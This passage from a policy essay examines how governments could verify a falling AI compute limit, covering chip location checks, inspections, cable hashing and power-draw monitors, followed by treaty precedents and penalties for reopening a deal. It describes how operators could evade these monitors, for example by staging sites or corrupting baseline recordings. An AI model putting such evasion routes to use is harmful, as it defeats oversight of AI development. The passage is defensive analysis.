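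They also have to do this in time. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a training run might use 40% of that. With 10,000 chips, reaching the limit in the earlier example takes

10^26 / (10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days

The example schedule lowers that limit to 2.5 × 10^25 after one year and 8.3 × 10^24 after two. As the limit falls, inspectors have less time available.

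| Chips | Time to reach 10^26 | Time to reach 2.5 × 10^25 | Time to reach 8.3 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 2 years | 240 days |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 72 days | 24 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 7 days | 2.4 days |

When the agreement is signed, a site with 1,000 chips needs little monitoring unless it is secretly working with other sites. Monthly checks are enough for a site with 10,000. Two years later, the larger site could break the limit between checks. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so a limit that keeps falling will eventually drop below what those methods can reliably detect.

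### Six ways to check

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features inside chips, taps on the network, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, once fully developed, should be enough to verify compliance on its own. The table groups the same methods by what an inspector would do. It lists chip tracking and site visits separately, and combines the three layers that rely on people.

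| Method | What it can show | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records and location checks | Where chips are | Forged records, stolen chip identities | Records now, location checks in about a year |
| Inspection of data centres | How many working chips a site has | Staged sites | Now |
| On-chip measurement | What each chip ran | Tampering, distrust of the manufacturer | Years away |
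| Network monitoring | Whether traffic matches the declared work | Results that leave by another route | Design only |
| Analysis of declared workloads | Whether the declared work explains the computing power used | Hidden work within the margin of error | Laboratory tests |
| Human sources | Secret projects | Small, loyal or frightened teams | Now |

### Where the chips are

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced chips, and developers are getting better at splitting a training run among several sites. The parties would keep a register of each chip's serial number, owner and location. Paperwork alone is weak evidence because people can forge it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald,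 2026) gives checks on export documents its lowest rating for effectiveness.

A better method is to time how quickly a chip answers a signal from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Engineers have built a rough version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own for its newer Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers up to $12.5 million a year, which is very little for a chipmaker.

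A capable state might still manipulate the timing or steal the secret key that identifies a chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences. The timing method also can't locate chips in a warehouse or on a ship. It produces only a report, as *5G CATS* (2026) points out, so somebody else has to act on it.

American law may soon require location checks on exported AI chips. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to add the Chip Security Act, which requires these checks, to the annual defence bill. The equipment could later help verify an international agreement, but Beijing has good reason to distrust a system that an American company runs to enforce American export controls.

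Inspectors could also begin visiting sites almost at once to count chips, check serial numbers and install cameras. However, a site may have staged what they see. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers stood in for the missing equipment during an inspection. Inspectors should therefore switch machines on as well as read the labels.

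Avellar and Grunewald suggest a cheaper check, in which inspectors pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby embassy. An owner whose chips were in another country would struggle to deliver them in time. Data centres replace some chips every year anyway, so the extra work would be small.

Inspectors can't be everywhere, so they have to sample. If they visit 10% of sites each month, chosen at random, the chance that they visit one particular site within a year is

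1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 0.72

This chance of finding a violation assumes that it stays in one place and the inspectors always recognise it. If they recognise it half the time, the chance falls to 46%. They may also find it too late. A site with 10,000 chips reaches 10^26 operations after about nine monthly rounds, by which time the inspectors have a 61% chance of having found it. With the limit at 2.5 × 10^25, there is time for only two rounds, and the chance is 19%.

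Visiting the sites in rotation would guarantee that inspectors saw all of them within ten months. But after each visit, the site's operators would know that another wouldn't come for a while. A mixture is probably best, with a guaranteed visit each year and random ones in between.

### What the chips are doing

Inspectors can count a site's chips to learn what computations it could run, but they need evidence from the chips, the network or the electricity supply to learn what it actually ran.

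Security features inside a chip could make the chip keep a signed record of its work. Secure boot allows the chip to run only approved system software, and Confidential Computing can run an agreed test on secret data and release only the result. Chipmakers already sell versions of both, and the UK AI Security Institute has used Confidential Computing in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. If it worked perfectly, on-chip measurement would leave the smallest margin of error of any method. But Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable, and governments might have to replace chips they cannot secure.

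A government would also have to trust a chip that its rival may have helped to design or build. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, try to avoid this problem by monitoring the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. Their device computes hashes of all the data that pass through. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change. The inspectors keep the hashes and the developer keeps the data. Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the developer must produce the matching data inside a secure facility, which re-runs the work to check that the developer declared it honestly. Optical splitters let the developer see everything that goes to the inspectors, so neither side has to trust the other's equipment.

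If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random challenges find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 challenges have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record, however much traffic the data centre handles. The device is still only a design, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. It is meant to stop a developer from secretly sending out the results of hidden work, but it doesn't directly prevent the work. Somebody must also make sure that no data leaves through cables the device doesn't cover or is carried out by hand.

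Analysis of declared workloads resembles a financial audit. The developer reports every large job, and the inspectors re-run a sample on computers that both sides trust. They then check that the reported jobs account for nearly all the chips' time. Power meters could help because every operation uses energy.

Power readings are poor evidence of how much computation took place. The energy needed for an operation varies with the numbers involved, their format and the chip's settings, so a small job can use as much electricity as a large one. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this on Nvidia's A100 chips and calculated how much hidden work the readings could not rule out.

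| What the inspectors have | Hidden work they can't rule out, as a share of the machine's capacity |
|---|---|
| Power readings, worst case in theory | 116% |
| Power readings, against a schedule built to deceive them | At least 41% |
| Power readings, with re-running of declared work under the tightest restrictions | 5.9% |

The worst case exceeds 100% because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work. Suppose the same shares apply to 10,000 chips of the speed used above, and all hidden operations count towards the limit. At 41%, a developer could secretly reach 10^26 operations in about 280 days, about as fast as a declared training run, which uses only 40% of the chips' capacity. At 5.9%, it would take more than five years. Re-running the declared work therefore limits hidden work far more than the meter does. With 100,000 chips, however, a developer could reach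 10^26 operations in about 200 days even at 5.9%.

Electrical signals are more useful for identifying what kind of work a chip is doing. Earlier systems learned to recognise training from examples and were right about 97% of the time, but one caught only 43% of training disguised in a way its examples didn't include. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead describes a system that learns what permitted work looks like. A sensor clamped to the power supply of one H200 chip recorded the current during permitted work, and software then flagged anything that looked different. The system detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

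The test used only one chip and a model of 168 million parameters, and the operator did not adapt to the detector. It also showed that if the operator corrupts the baseline recordings, the monitor can miss hidden training while appearing to work normally. Inspectors would therefore need to supervise the recording closely, which would require more access to the site.

### What people know

Training a frontier model takes many people, and any of them might reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes and interviews, which need no new technology. National intelligence agencies will monitor compliance in any case. Wasil and colleagues describe two cases that support this advice. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's nuclear programme in 2002, and defectors exposed the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, which violated a convention that had no inspections.

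Governments can encourage people to report violations. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the Senate passed a bill in 2026 that would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines collected for illegal chip exports. It would also bar employers from punishing staff who report violations.

Nobody can calculate a detection rate for methods like these. They work less well against a small team of loyal people, or in a country where talking to foreign inspectors is dangerous. A government that relies on intelligence may also be unable to prove its accusation without revealing its source. Human sources are therefore often better at telling inspectors where to look than at settling a dispute.

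### How soon the methods could work

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assesses which kinds of agreement governments could verify. It makes pessimistic assumptions, including rapid algorithmic progress and efficient training across many sites.

| Type of agreement | Verifiable now? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
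| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating work in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

The Shenzhen understanding belongs in the last row. A compute limit has better prospects, but five years is a long wait when the limit keeps falling.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near term, even though they think most methods need years of research. Physical access can often replace missing technology, so sufficiently frightened governments could begin with inspectors and cameras. The two reports are compatible because Scher and Thiergart assume enough political will to let inspectors in. Chinese and Western researchers are already doing some of the preparation together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) sets out ways to turn goals for AI into claims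 that each country could check.

### When the alarm is wrong

Kimpson's sensor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of watching a single chip. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if that rate held, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to combine the signals before accusing anyone, and even then most accusations could be wrong.

Suppose that an agreement covers 1,000 companies and 1% of them cheat. A test catches 90% of the cheats, and wrongly flags 5% of the honest companies. It will flag 9 of the 10 cheats and about 50 of the 990 honest companies. The chance that a flagged company is really cheating is

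(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

so about 85% of the alarms are false. The result depends heavily on how common cheating is. If 10% of companies cheated, the same test would be right two times in three.

False alarms give both sides a reason to reopen the agreement. The accused government can say that inspectors are harassing its companies, and demand fewer visits. The government that received the alarm can say that only wider access will reassure it. Because each demand rests on a real event, opportunism is hard to recognise. One useful check is whether the party completed the agreed investigation before it demanded new terms.

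The agreement therefore needs to provide for such an investigation. If inspectors follow each alarm with a second test that is equally accurate and fails for unrelated reasons, an alarm that both tests confirm is right about 77% of the time. A surprise visit might serve as the second test, but another power sensor would not, because whatever caused a false alarm in the first would probably cause one in the second. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating gradually, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation and more intrusive checks, and only later to a temporary pause or a partial penalty. During the early steps, neither side should be allowed to suspend its duties.

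Who raises the alarm also matters. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 verification procedures in 33 arms control treaties. In treaties between two countries, the parties supplied the inspectors 95% of the time. In larger treaties, an international institution did so almost half the time, and its findings are harder to dismiss as political. States are also reluctant to accuse a country that has a powerful friend, so Andersson Sundén and colleagues would let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically. Given how many alarms are false, an automatic trigger should lead to the second test, not a public accusation.

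### Verification as a late condition

Two governments can accept a restraint and then disagree about how to verify it. If the agreement doesn't specify the method, either government can make its compliance conditional on new inspections and say that it is only being careful. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns that some objections to AI verification will be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements".

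#### Three inspections or seven

From 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Western governments wanted to inspect suspicious sites. The offers below come from TIME's *world test ban chronology* and a newspaper report from April 1963, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

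| Date | Western position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 inspections a year | 3 a year |
| November 1961 | Inspections still required | None, because the West would send "NATO spies" |
| February 1963 | 7 a year | 2 or 3 a year |
| April 1963 | Reportedly 30 over seven years | A hint that even 2 or 3 might be withdrawn |

The two sides gave different accounts of the last gap. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, believed that American officials had told Soviet officials that two or three inspections would be enough. He complained that he had persuaded his government to accept this, and that the Americans had then asked for more. The US State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* records the American negotiator's recollection that the Soviet deputy foreign minister had asked whether two or three would be enough. President Kennedy told Khrushchev that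 the American negotiator had mentioned only a figure between eight and ten.

Seven inspections therefore seemed like a late condition to Khrushchev, while Kennedy saw the number as a concession, down from twenty, to a government that had already withdrawn an offer once. They had no signed text with which to settle the disagreement, and each side relied on its own memory of a conversation.

Science couldn't settle the number of inspections either. The US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records disagreement within Kennedy's own administration about how many it needed. *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, by Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, reported a "complete impasse". Washington had considered falling back to five or six inspections, but Wiesner saw no evidence that Moscow would accept that. Daley argues that each number reflected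 how much risk a government would tolerate, so a better seismograph could have narrowed the dispute but not ended it.

#### North Korea's verification protocol

In 2007 North Korea agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea to disable its main nuclear site at Yongbyon and declare all its nuclear programmes by the end of the year. In return it would receive fuel, and the United States would begin removing it from the American list of state sponsors of terrorism. An earlier statement by the six governments had made "verifiable" denuclearisation the goal, but the 2007 deal did not say how or when anyone would check the declaration.

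North Korea delivered the declaration of its nuclear programs in June 2008, six months late. President George W. Bush then told Congress that he intended to remove the country from the US list of state sponsors of terrorism, which he could do after 45 days. In July, the six governments in the talks agreed that verification would include site visits, documents and interviews, and that any other measure would need unanimous consent. The United States then sought much wider access, including samples and visits to undeclared sites. North Korea was still on the list when the 45 days ended in August.

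North Korea said Washington had added a condition. By its account, the deal had promised removal in exchange for disabling the site and making the declaration, and had left verification to a later phase. Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, lent this account some support in a speech that June, when she acknowledged that Washington had moved verification from the third phase to the second. North Korea stopped disabling the site and later barred inspectors from its plutonium plant.

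According to the American account, a declaration that nobody could check was of little use. North Korea had a record of false statements. It denied having an enrichment programme, but American laboratories had reportedly found traces of enriched uranium on material it had handed over. Samples mattered because they can reveal how much plutonium a country has made, and in 1992 they had exposed a gap in an earlier North Korean declaration.

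Washington gave way first, removing North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism on 11 October 2008. It announced that the two governments had agreed on sampling, and on visits to undeclared sites if both consented. A month later North Korea said that the written agreement covered only document reviews, interviews and visits to Yongbyon. Part of what Washington had announced rested on spoken understandings. Talks on a written protocol failed in December. In spring 2009 North Korea expelled the remaining inspectors and tested another bomb.

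Washington's suspicion proved justified in 2010, when North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant. But Washington's handling of its demand for samples does less well on the questions that separate justified revision from opportunism. It had distrusted North Korea's declarations since the 1990s, so the drafters could easily have foreseen the need for samples, and it withheld what it had promised while it asked for them. North Korea used the gap in the agreement to avoid a check that would probably have exposed it. A page on sampling in the 2007 deal would have forced both governments to have this argument before either had carried out its obligations. They might then have failed to reach a deal, but they would have found out earlier that they could not agree.

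### Transparency and security

Moscow's fear of spies and North Korea's refusal of samples could each have been sincere or an excuse for cheating. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare mainly because of a tradeoff in monitoring. As Daley summarises their work, inspectors need enough access to judge whether a state is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. The fear of spying has some basis, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government.

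A deal is possible only if one side can safely allow at least as much access as the other needs to be reassured. In the 1963 nuclear test ban talks, one side needed at least seven inspections, or perhaps five, and the other would allow at most three. Bargaining skill can't close that gap if both limits are genuine. Someone has to change the limits, for instance by finding a verification method that reveals less or proposing an obligation that is easier to check.

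The difficulty of verifying compliance depends partly on the technology. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to identify. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who examines it may learn trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed system for verifying the biological weapons ban partly because of such concerns.

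A big data centre is easy to see, but its use is harder to verify because the same chips may serve customers, scientists and spies. Inspectors checking one training run might also learn how fast a country can bring computing power into use, where its bottlenecks are, and how its best developer trains models.

New technology could let inspectors check compliance without seeing confidential information. In one scheme that Harack and colleagues describe, a data centre that both sides have inspected runs the checks without revealing the underlying data. Cankaya and colleagues' hashes serve a similar purpose. An inspector would learn only that a run stayed below the limit.

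Daley doubts that this solves the problem. A rival might combine even a series of bare "yes" answers with satellite pictures and hiring data to work out how often a laboratory starts new experiments. As AI gets better at such inferences, governments may release less. The other side then becomes less certain and asks for more, so better monitoring can make agreement harder. Whether this happens probably depends on how the monitoring system is designed. A system that reports once a quarter reveals much less than one that reports every hour, but once the limit has fallen, a developer has enough time to break it between quarterly reports.

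### Agree on inspections first, and start with less

Governments should settle the terms of inspection in the same text as the duties that inspectors will check. Before signing, a government that finds the inspections too intrusive can ask for a weaker duty. After signing, it can only refuse access, which makes it look guilty, or accept a demand it didn't account for when it agreed to the deal. MIRI's proposal for an agreement led by the United States and China (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes both limits on training and the means of verifying them, because the parties don't trust each other.

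For the two governments in the compute example, the text should answer at least these questions:

- How large a violation must inspectors be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability?
- Which sites may they visit, how often, and who chooses?
- What may they measure or take away, and who else may see it?
- How many alarms, from which methods, justify a surprise visit?
- What happens if a method stops working?

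Verification methods will fail as chips and algorithms change, and a party that wants to leave the agreement can present every failure as proof that nobody can verify it. The technical panel that adjusts the compute limit could also approve replacement methods, provided they reveal no more information than the old ones did. Methods that require greater access should need both governments' consent.

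Settling all of this takes time, and the governments may not succeed. If they don't, a smaller agreement that they can check is better than a larger one that leaves inspections for later. The test-ban negotiators eventually chose the smaller agreement by dropping underground tests from the proposed ban, since only those required inspections on Soviet territory. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, they then needed only 12 days to agree on a ban covering the atmosphere, space and the sea.

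The 1963 test ban did not cover underground tests, and the United States and the Soviet Union carried out hundreds of them in the following decades. Governments did not adopt a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it is still not in force. A small agreement can reduce the pressure for a larger one, because it deals with the part that worries the public most, which in 1963 was radioactive fallout. But the alternative in 1963 was probably no ban at all, since after years of talks the two sides still differed by four on how many inspections to allow.

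The United States and China have started small, with a dialogue and an incident channel that require no inspectors (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A sensible next step would be to require declarations of large chip clusters and allow visits to count the chips. Counting exposes fewer secrets than monitoring what the chips do, and it still establishes an upper limit on how much training can happen at the declared sites. Daley suggests another modest requirement, advance notice of any training run above a threshold, which would let development continue but make surprises less likely.

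The governments could use these early stages to test the harder methods together. Scientists from several countries did similar work on detecting nuclear tests for two decades before the 1996 treaty, though AI negotiators would need results much sooner. But every new stage gives each side another chance to add conditions, so the first agreement should name the test that a monitoring method has to pass, who will judge it, and which duty begins once it passes. If the method fails, the existing duties should continue, so that neither government can use the failure as a reason to leave.

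## Making it costly to reopen an agreement

Even if inspectors prove that a party has stopped keeping its promise, that party can carry on unless it would lose something by doing so. The parties can decide in advance what a violator would lose, and it is best to do this before signing, while each still worries about what the other might do.

Reopening an agreement should bring a penalty when a party withholds what it owes, but little or none when it keeps performing and only asks for a change. Otherwise, a party with a good reason for revision would have to choose between keeping quiet and breaking the agreement.

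| Means | What the party stands to lose | What the means needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Money or another asset | A holder both sides trust, and someone to rule on forfeiture |
| Reciprocal suspension | The other side's performance | A benefit that the injured party can afford to withhold |
| Phased exchange | The remaining stages | Benefits that divide into small parts |
| Snapback | Relief from earlier sanctions | Countries willing to apply the sanctions again |
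| Outside judge | The power to decide its own case | Parties that leave the judge in place |
| Statute | Fines, and the freedom to change a promise quietly | Lawmakers who keep the duty strong |
| Technical lock | The ability to break the rule at all | Chips or software that neither side can secretly alter |

### Deposits

A deposit deters a party if the chance of losing it, multiplied by its size, exceeds what the party would gain by reopening. If D is the deposit, p the chance of forfeiting it and G the gain, the condition is

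p·D > G

With a gain of 4 and a 50% chance of forfeiture, the deposit must exceed 8. At a 90% chance, a deposit of 4.5 would be enough, and at 10% it would have to exceed 40. Better verification therefore reduces the deposit needed.

An honest party can lose its deposit by mistake. If that happens with probability q, only the difference between the two chances deters anyone, so the condition becomes

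(p − q)·D > G

With q at 5%, the deposit must exceed about 8.9, and an honest party would lose 0.44 on average. With q at 25%, the deposit must exceed 16, and an honest party's average loss rises to 4. That is as much as a dishonest party would gain by reopening the agreement, and few would sign on those terms. Since most alarms from an inspection system may be false, nobody should forfeit a deposit until an investigation has finished.

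Companies can fairly easily make an agreement costly to reopen. The first buyer of the bankrupt Character.AI, for example, had to pay a deposit, and the sale went before a judge. This is harder for major powers, because no judge has authority over them and there is no obvious bank they would trust to hold a deposit.

The Algiers Accords of 1981, which ended the hostage crisis between Iran and the United States, are a partial precedent for deposits. They put $1 billion of Iran's frozen money into an account at a subsidiary of the Dutch central bank, which used it to pay Americans who won claims against Iran at a tribunal in The Hague. Iran also promised to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million, but when the balance fell below that level in late 1992, Iran did not restore it. The tribunal ruled in 2000 that Iran had broken its promise. The money was security for debts, which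 is slightly different from a penalty, but the case shows why a party should pay its full deposit at the start, since it could reopen a promise to pay more later.

The precedent is less helpful for the United States and China. Washington already controlled Iran's money in 1981, but neither the United States nor China would have to hand anything over today. Beijing also has good reason to doubt that money abroad is safe. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and even neutral Switzerland joined the sanctions. The two governments could split their deposits among banks in several countries and require most of those banks to agree before anyone released the money. They could also hold each other's deposits, but then each would be tempted to find a violation so that it could keep the money.

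In 1983, the economist Oliver Williamson suggested a way to reduce that temptation, in work on how companies use "hostages" to support their contracts. The best hostage is one that its owner values highly and its holder does not. AI chips might qualify. Each government could store some of its chips under seal in a third country, with a lock that makes them useless to the host. But chips lose value quickly. If their value halves every two years, a deposit worth 16 at signature falls to 8 after two years, and the owner has to add more, as Iran was supposed to.

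A deposit also works only against moderate temptations, such as delaying an inspection or demanding one more concession. A government that expects a breach to give it a permanent lead in AI would willingly forfeit almost any deposit.

### Suspension and staged benefits

The injured party can stop performing instead of collecting money in advance. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, if one side of a two-party treaty commits a material (serious) breach, the other may suspend the treaty in whole or in part.

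Suspension works like a deposit that the offender loses gradually. If the offender gains 4 from a breach and loses 1 for each month of suspension, the suspension must last more than four months to deter the breach. If the offender thinks it has only a 50% chance of being caught, it must expect a suspension of more than eight months if caught. But suspension usually hurts both sides. If the injured party loses 0.5 each month, it loses 4 over eight months, and the offender may reasonably expect it to end the suspension early.

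A compute limit makes this problem worse. If one government trains models above the limit, the obvious response is for the other to do the same, which removes the safety that both wanted from the agreement. It makes more sense to suspend something that mainly the offender values, such as chip exports or lower tariffs. The parties should also name duties that nobody may suspend, such as maintaining a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is most useful when relations are bad. Article 60 has a similar exception for rules in humanitarian treaties that protect people.

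Suspending obligations in small steps leaves more room for repair than suspending them all at once. In May 2019, a year after the United States left the nuclear deal, Iran began to abandon its limits under the deal in stages about 60 days apart. It said it would reverse these steps if it got its economic benefits back. The European governments had time to respond, but they could not restore the trade that American sanctions had stopped, so Iran went on to the next stage.

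Phased exchange reduces the temptation to reopen an agreement. Suppose a party could gain 40 by collecting all its benefits and then demanding more. If the two sides exchange benefits in ten equal stages, it can gain only about 4 at any one time. With a 50% chance of forfeiture, a deposit of just over 8 would then be enough to deter it, instead of just over 80.

Some benefits can't be delivered in parts. In the 2007 deal, North Korea's partners could deliver fuel in shipments, but the United States could remove the country from its terrorism list only once, and the dispute over verification centered on that step. Some benefits also can't be taken back. If the United States released a batch of chips every quarter after inspectors confirmed that China was complying, it could stop the next batch but not recover those already delivered. The most valuable items should therefore come late, and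 a deposit should cover the final stage, when neither side has anything left to withhold.

### Snapback and its use against Iran

Snapback is the automatic return of sanctions when a party breaks its obligations. Normally, Russia or China could veto any new UN sanctions on Iran. Under Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, a veto could instead bring sanctions back. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*, a participant in the deal could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance" and start a 30-day period. Unless the Council voted to continue sanctions relief, the old sanctions returned. Britain, France or the United States could veto continued relief, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning.

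The resolution was due to expire after ten years, in October 2025. On 28 August Britain, France and Germany triggered the process, accusing Iran of "clear and deliberate" violations, according to the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*. They had offered to postpone it if Iran resumed talks with the United States on a comprehensive agreement, met its obligations to the UN's nuclear inspectors and dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium, according to UKPOL's *UK, France and Germany trigger UN ‘snapback’ over Iran*. No agreement followed, and the Council failed to extend the sanctions relief. The three governments said in a statement published by the German Federal Foreign Office that six earlier resolutions came back into force on 27 September.

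Iran called the move illegal and said that all the restrictions would end on 18 October anyway (*Statement by the Foreign Ministry of the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). Russia and China agreed, arguing that the United States had caused the crisis by leaving the deal in 2018. Russia added that the Europeans had lost the right to use snapback through their own violations.

The two countries then obstructed enforcement. More than nine months into 2026, the Council's committee on the sanctions had no chair and could not work. China and Russia rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts meant to report violations, and in September they vetoed a renewal of its mandate, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). Britain maintains that the sanctions still bind every UN member. That is probably the better reading of the resolution,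 but the sanctions cost Iran little if its largest oil customer doesn't recognise them.

The threat of snapback also did not keep Iran within the limits, which it had been exceeding since 2019. Iran had by then lost most of the deal's benefits to American sanctions, so the return of UN sanctions was a relatively small threat. Snapback deters a party only while it still has something to lose. The sanctions also did not change Iran's behaviour much after they returned. Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, reported that the nuclear agency's board voted that September to refer Iran to the Council for non-compliance. However, Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, so it is hard to separate the effect of the sanctions from that of the war.

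Another weakness of the mechanism was that each participant judged for itself whether a breach was significant, and could then trade its right to act for something else. Two of the European conditions concerned Iran's existing duties or its nuclear stock. The condition about talks with Washington went further, because the 2015 deal did not oblige Iran to negotiate another one. The Europeans were now using a threat meant to prevent reopening to seek new terms. They did offer more time in return, and they were in a hurry because they would lose the mechanism in October if they did not use it.

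An AI agreement could use snapback for tariffs or export controls, which a government can restore without help from the Security Council. The agreement should state who may trigger snapback. In 2020 the first Trump administration tried to use it two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal, and most of the Council refused to recognise its right to do so. A finding by the technical panel could start the process, and sanctions could return in stages, so that a government would not have to choose between ignoring a breach and ending the whole deal.

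### The judge in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract

How well a forfeiture clause works depends on who decides whether its conditions are met. Microsoft and OpenAI have tried several ways of assigning that decision since Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019.

OpenAI's original deal with Microsoft gave Microsoft rights only to technology short of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and its nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached it. Any such system would then fall outside Microsoft's licences, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI’s six-member board will decide when we’ve attained AGI*. OpenAI could therefore end much of Microsoft's benefit by its own decision. As Hart's theory predicts, that right gave OpenAI a lot of bargaining power even if it never used it.

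Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the clause through its later versions.

| Date | What ended or limited Microsoft's rights | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | AGI, as OpenAI's charter defined it | OpenAI's board |
| 2023, as reported later | Systems able to earn about $100 billion for early investors | Not public |
| October 2025 | AGI, but only for some rights | OpenAI declared it and an expert panel verified it |
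| April 2026 | Fixed dates | Nobody needed to |

The profit test was more precise than the charter, but it measured profit rather than capability. A company could build a system that outperformed people at most work and still lose money on it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported at the time that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

In June 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm and needed Microsoft's approval. Microsoft withheld its approval to get the AGI clause removed, according to another report in The Decoder. This was closer to an ordinary trade than to hold-up, because Microsoft already had the right to refuse and OpenAI was asking for something new.

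Both companies gained something in October. Microsoft (2025) announced that it supported the restructuring and that its rights to models and products would last until 2032, including models developed after AGI. It also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. An independent panel would verify any declaration of AGI, and OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel had done so. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or until 2030, whichever came first.

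The panel only partly solved the problem of a party judging its own case. It could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI, so neither Microsoft nor anyone outside the two companies could ask for a ruling. TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* also pointed out that nobody knew who would sit on the panel, who would choose them or how they would decide. If one company could have influenced the appointments, it would have regained much of the power the panel was meant to take away.

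OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement on 27 February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later they replaced both. Under the amended contract, OpenAI's payments continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, according to OpenAI (2026). Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement did not mention a panel. The immediate cause was reportedly unrelated to AGI. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft thought this might break their contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

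A panel can stop one party from changing the meaning of a contract on its own, but it can't stop both parties from agreeing that they no longer need the panel. Usually that is fine, because a contract that the parties could never change would be a bad one. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, both gained from fixed dates, which left them with nothing to argue about.

It is less satisfactory when the agreement also protects people outside it. The 2019 clause kept AGI out of a commercial licence and left it under a nonprofit whose mission was to benefit humanity. People who cared about that protection had no vote in April 2026. If two governments agree on a compute limit, other countries will be in the same position. Drafters who want the protection to last can require an outsider's consent to any amendment, as the US Senate did after the ABM dispute. A 90-day waiting period before an amendment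 takes effect would be easier to accept and at least give outsiders time to object.

Protection also depends on what the judge can order. In August 2026 a court cancelled the government's punishment of Anthropic but did not restore the contract terms Anthropic had wanted. A panel that can order a party to resume performance, or release a deposit, gives better protection.

### Laws that turn a published promise into a duty

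When a developer makes a promise to the public, nobody can hold a deposit or suspend performance, but a legislature can make the promise enforceable. California did this with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from 1 January 2027.

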